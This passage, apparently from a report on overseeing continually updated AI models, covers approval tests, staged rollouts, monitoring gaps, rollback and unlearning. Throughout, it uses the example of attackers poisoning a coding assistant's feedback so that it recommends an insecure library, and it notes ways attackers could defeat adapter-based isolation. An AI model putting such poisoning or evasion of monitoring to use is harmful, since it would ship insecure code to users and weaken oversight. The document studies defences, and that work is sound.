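Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated an extreme case in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. A developer started with the best possible model, so any change could only make it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, learned only whether each one passed, and pushed further in the same direction when one did. With a 10% error rate for each test, the developer had a 75% chance of getting at least one inferior version approved. By the end, the model's score had fallen by 0.025 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect,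 although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

Few developers would set out to exploit the test, as this one did. But a company that releases only the versions that pass will get some of the same effect, because some versions pass by luck.

A simple correction is to divide the permitted chance of a wrong approval among all the tests that the developer might run. The next version may depend on whether the last one passed, so the number of possible tests roughly doubles with each update and reaches 32,767 for 15 updates. If the total chance of a wrong approval must stay below 10%, the limit for each test is about three in a million, and a real improvement has to be very large to pass.

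The researchers found less wasteful methods. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests. Their best method also accounts for how similar each version is to one the developer could have produced by following a fixed plan. In a simulation with up to 15 mostly beneficial updates, the simple correction approved two on average and this method approved 5.5. The final model scored 0.75 with the simple correction and 0.80 with this method.

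These results are encouraging for a hospital that updates a model every month, but they provide little evidence about a system updated 1,750 times a year. The operator of such a system would be wiser to keep adding new test cases and to hold back a secret set that it uses only occasionally.

### How small losses add up

A test usually has to tolerate small losses, since measurements vary by chance and an update may be worth having even if it makes one thing slightly worse. Suppose an operator accepts any version that scores no more than one percentage point below the last. If each update loses a hundredth of a point, every version will pass easily, but after a year with 1,750 updates the score will have fallen by 17.5 points.

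If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before it, a long series of approved drugs can get steadily worse. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same problem in medical AI. They simulated models that diagnose a disease, and measured sensitivity (the share of sick people a model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). A new version could lose up to five points on one measure if it improved on the other.

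In one simulation, each proposed version lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one version to the next. Each change was acceptable by itself, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

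| Approval rule | Slow decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each version with the original prevented most of the slow decline. It worked badly once the model had improved, because a version could lose most of the improvement and still beat the original. An operator that wants to keep the improvement also has to compare each new version with more recent ones.

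The error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period. In these simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any 15 rounds, or about one in every 75 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is far enough in the past. A related rule gives the developer extra budget for each version that proves clearly better than the last benchmark.

At one update every five hours, 15 rounds last about three days, and the same budget would allow up to 23 bad approvals a year. To limit the expected number to 0.2 for the whole year, the operator would have to hold each test's error rate to about 0.01%, and few real improvements would be large enough to pass such a strict test quickly.

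A cautious approval rule also delays good updates. When the simulated developer kept retraining on more data, the budgeted rule ended with a sensitivity of 95.2%, almost the same as the 95.8% from approving everything. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% with the rule and 92.2% with approving everything, so patients would have had worse predictions under the rule.

The guarantee also depends on a fairly stable world. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, the budgeted rule finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. This problem is hard to avoid because a changing world is one of the main reasons to keep learning. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses it. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years,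 with an automatic rule approving updates in between.

### Releasing a version in stages

Tests will miss some harmful updates, so an operator should also limit how many people receive a new version before seeing how it behaves. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026), a paper mostly by Google employees, recommends controlled releases such as silent shadow trials and staged rollouts.

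In a shadow trial, the new version receives real requests but nobody acts on its answers. The hospital could run a new ward alarm this way for a month and compare its silent warnings with the old alarm's. The comparison would show whether the new version had stopped warning about certain patients, but not how nurses would react to the new warnings. Similarly, a shadow trial of a coding assistant wouldn't show whether users would like its new suggestions.

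In a staged rollout, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users, then to a larger share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an assistant handles a million sessions every five hours and an update causes a fault in one session in 100. Releasing it to 1% of users would cause 100 faulty sessions in the first five hours, while releasing it to everyone would cause 10,000. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions is harder to catch, because there is a 37% chance that it won't occur in those first 10,000 sessions.

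An automatic stopping rule specifies what will halt the rollout, such as a certain rise in crashes or complaints, and what the software should do next. The rule has to allow for repeated checking. If the operator checks five times as data builds up, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, a harmless update has about a 14% chance of triggering the rule. Feng, Emerson and Simon deal with this by dividing the permitted error among the checks. A stopping rule works only for faults that show up quickly. Insecure code could pass through every stage without a complaint, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues doubt that complaints alone are enough for monitoring health AI.

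A staged release also takes time. If a version spends one day with 1% of users and another with 10%, the company will have produced about ten newer versions before that one reaches everyone. The company could run the fast cycle on 1% of its users and release the result to everyone else once a week, but it would then have only 1% of the feedback. Collecting what Composer now gets in five hours would take about three weeks. A company therefore has to give up either some of the speed of continuous learning or some of the protection of a staged release.

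### Drift limits, update logs and checks inside the model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several further safeguards for systems that change their weights in use. It says that "none of these are fully developed", but some of the experiments described earlier tested parts of them.

A drift limit would require a new evaluation whenever a system moved too far from the tested version, but choosing what to measure is difficult. A limit on the weights gives little assurance, because the experiments on In-Cell Learning ruined a model while keeping every weight within its small permitted range. Limits on behaviour look more promising. The defence against dormant poisoning used one to preserve a model's refusals, though its tests did not involve hostile users and it protected only the behaviour in its reference set.

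The operator must also decide when to move the reference point. Small changes can accumulate, as in bio-creep, if it moves after every update, but if it never moves, the limit will eventually block useful learning. Moving it only after a full evaluation seems a reasonable compromise.

Update logs would help investigators trace a harmful update to the data behind it, but they can't stop the update. The Initiative also suggests letting regulators monitor a system's behavior continuously, though someone would still have to decide which of the resulting alarms deserve attention.

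The most ambitious proposal is to check the model's internal mechanisms. Interpretability researchers try to identify which patterns of activity in a network, called features, produce a particular behaviour. If they found 50 features responsible for refusing harmful requests, software could check those features after every update instead of testing the model with many different prompts. These checks might also detect damage before the model's answers changed.

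Today's methods mostly describe a fixed network, and the Initiative calls for new ones that can follow a feature through many updates. Even with such methods, a feature could survive the updates while the model learned to act without using it.

The closest earlier experiment is the batch check for image classifiers, which caught most attacks but also rejected some clean batches. It measured only how much the model's internal responses changed overall, which is much simpler than checking whether a language model can still refuse harmful requests.

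### What operators do now

NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) draws on three workshops with government and outside experts and a review of 87 papers. It reports wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few accepted methods for doing it.

Many of the gaps concern basic steps. Participants lacked good sets of correct answers to compare a system's outputs with. They were unsure how to set a baseline, how large a change should trigger a review, and how often to monitor. Logs were often fragmented in systems spread across many computers. Automatic requests for feedback tend to get no answer, or answers only from unhappy users.

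A participant also pointed out that organisations may have no plan for handling an anomaly that monitoring finds, and others asked who is responsible for fixing it. For a system that updates several times a day, these gaps could matter more than the choice of statistical test, because an alarm won't stop the next update if nobody has the authority to act on it.

The survey records what experts found difficult. It doesn't measure how many companies monitor their systems well, and some may have good methods they keep private. But Naveed and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the technical literature. Methods for tracking accuracy and drift are fairly mature, but methods for tracking aspects such as fairness are less mature, and operators have few automated tools they can adapt to their own systems.

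### What a rollback restores

Once an operator finds a harmful update, the quickest repair is usually a rollback, which replaces the current version with an earlier one. This is simple if the operator has kept the old checkpoint and the surrounding software still works with it. Even then, it may take time. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o.

The operator also has to choose the right checkpoint to restore. If attackers have been promoting the insecure library for a month, yesterday's version will contain most of their influence. Going back a month removes it, along with everything useful from 144 updates. The model might stop writing dates day-first for programmers in Leeds, and an old security fault that the company had corrected could return. The company could preserve such fixes by keeping them outside the weights, for example in a filter.

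A rollback does not change the training data. If the attackers' ratings are still in the log, the restored model may learn from them again in the next update, five hours later. The operator should therefore stop all learning before restoring the checkpoint, and resume it only after dealing with the data. The operator also has to check any shared memory, since the restored model can still read a poisoned note.

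Rolling back an update can cause new errors if other systems have adapted to it. In the hospital example, an update to the risk score moved 100 elderly patients from 12% to 8%, below the 10% threshold for high risk. Suppose the vendor of the ward alarm then lowered its threshold to 7% so that these patients would get early warnings again. If the hospital later restores the old risk score, the 7% threshold will flag too many patients, and nurses will get more false alarms. The hospital would need to roll back both systems together.

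A rollback also cannot undo what people have already done with the outputs. Insecure code stays in customers' products until somebody replaces it, and a provider can warn those customers only if it has recorded which version generated which code. A participant in the NIST workshops pointed out that it may not even be possible to withdraw the bad version of a model that anyone can download.

### Removing what the model learned

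An operator that doesn't want to lose a month of updates could try unlearning, which means removing only the effect of the bad data. A common approach is further training that makes the unwanted output less likely, for example by penalising the model whenever it recommends the insecure library. This takes much less computation than retraining from the beginning.

It is hard to tell whether such a correction has removed the problem or only hidden it. The model may stop recommending the library in response to the prompts that the operator used, but still recommend it in Portuguese or midway through a long task. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that no method was reliable.

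*Sleeping Secrets* suggests that further training may draw out personal information that a model no longer readily reveals. If so, continued updates could bring back what the operator thought it had removed.

The most dependable way to undo a harmful update is to go back to a checkpoint from before the bad data arrived and repeat the later training without that data. The operator doesn't have to repeat the model's original training, but if each of the 144 lost updates takes an hour of computing, repeating them one after another would take six days.

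Deleting the attackers' ratings from the log may not be enough. By the second week, the assistant was recommending the insecure library to everyone, and honest programmers were accepting it. Their approvals also count as evidence in its favour. The operator has to find feedback on outputs that the attack had influenced and either discard it or check it separately. The rest of the log is also affected, though less severely, because it contains reactions to contaminated versions of the assistant and none to the clean ones that the operator is now training.

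A provider can plan ahead to reduce the computation that retraining takes. It might divide its users into 20 groups, train a separate adapter on each group's feedback, and combine the adapters' predictions. If all the attackers' accounts were in one group, the provider would need to retrain only that group's adapter, which would take about a twentieth of the computation. But each adapter would learn from less data, and attackers who spread their accounts across all 20 groups would force the provider to retrain every adapter.

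Clean retraining depends on records that the provider has to keep from the start:

- the checkpoints, and the state of the training program at each one
- the exact data in each update, in order, with the account it came from
- the version of the model that produced each rated output
- the filters, scoring rules, training settings and random seeds in use at the time
- any summaries, memories or new training examples that software made from the data

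Storing the checkpoints is manageable. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of five-hourly checkpoints would need about 350 terabytes. If the provider kept every checkpoint for a week and then one a week for a year, it would need about 17 terabytes, plus space for the state of the training program. If the provider discovered an old attack, it might then have to repeat up to a week of clean updates to return to the point just before the attack began.

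Feedback is harder to keep than checkpoints, for the privacy reasons discussed earlier. If the provider deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't repeat an update from two months ago, even if it has kept every checkpoint. It could train and thoroughly test a clean version every 30 days, before deleting the data, and use that version as the starting point for later repairs. The effects of an attack that went unnoticed for longer than 30 days would still be in that version.
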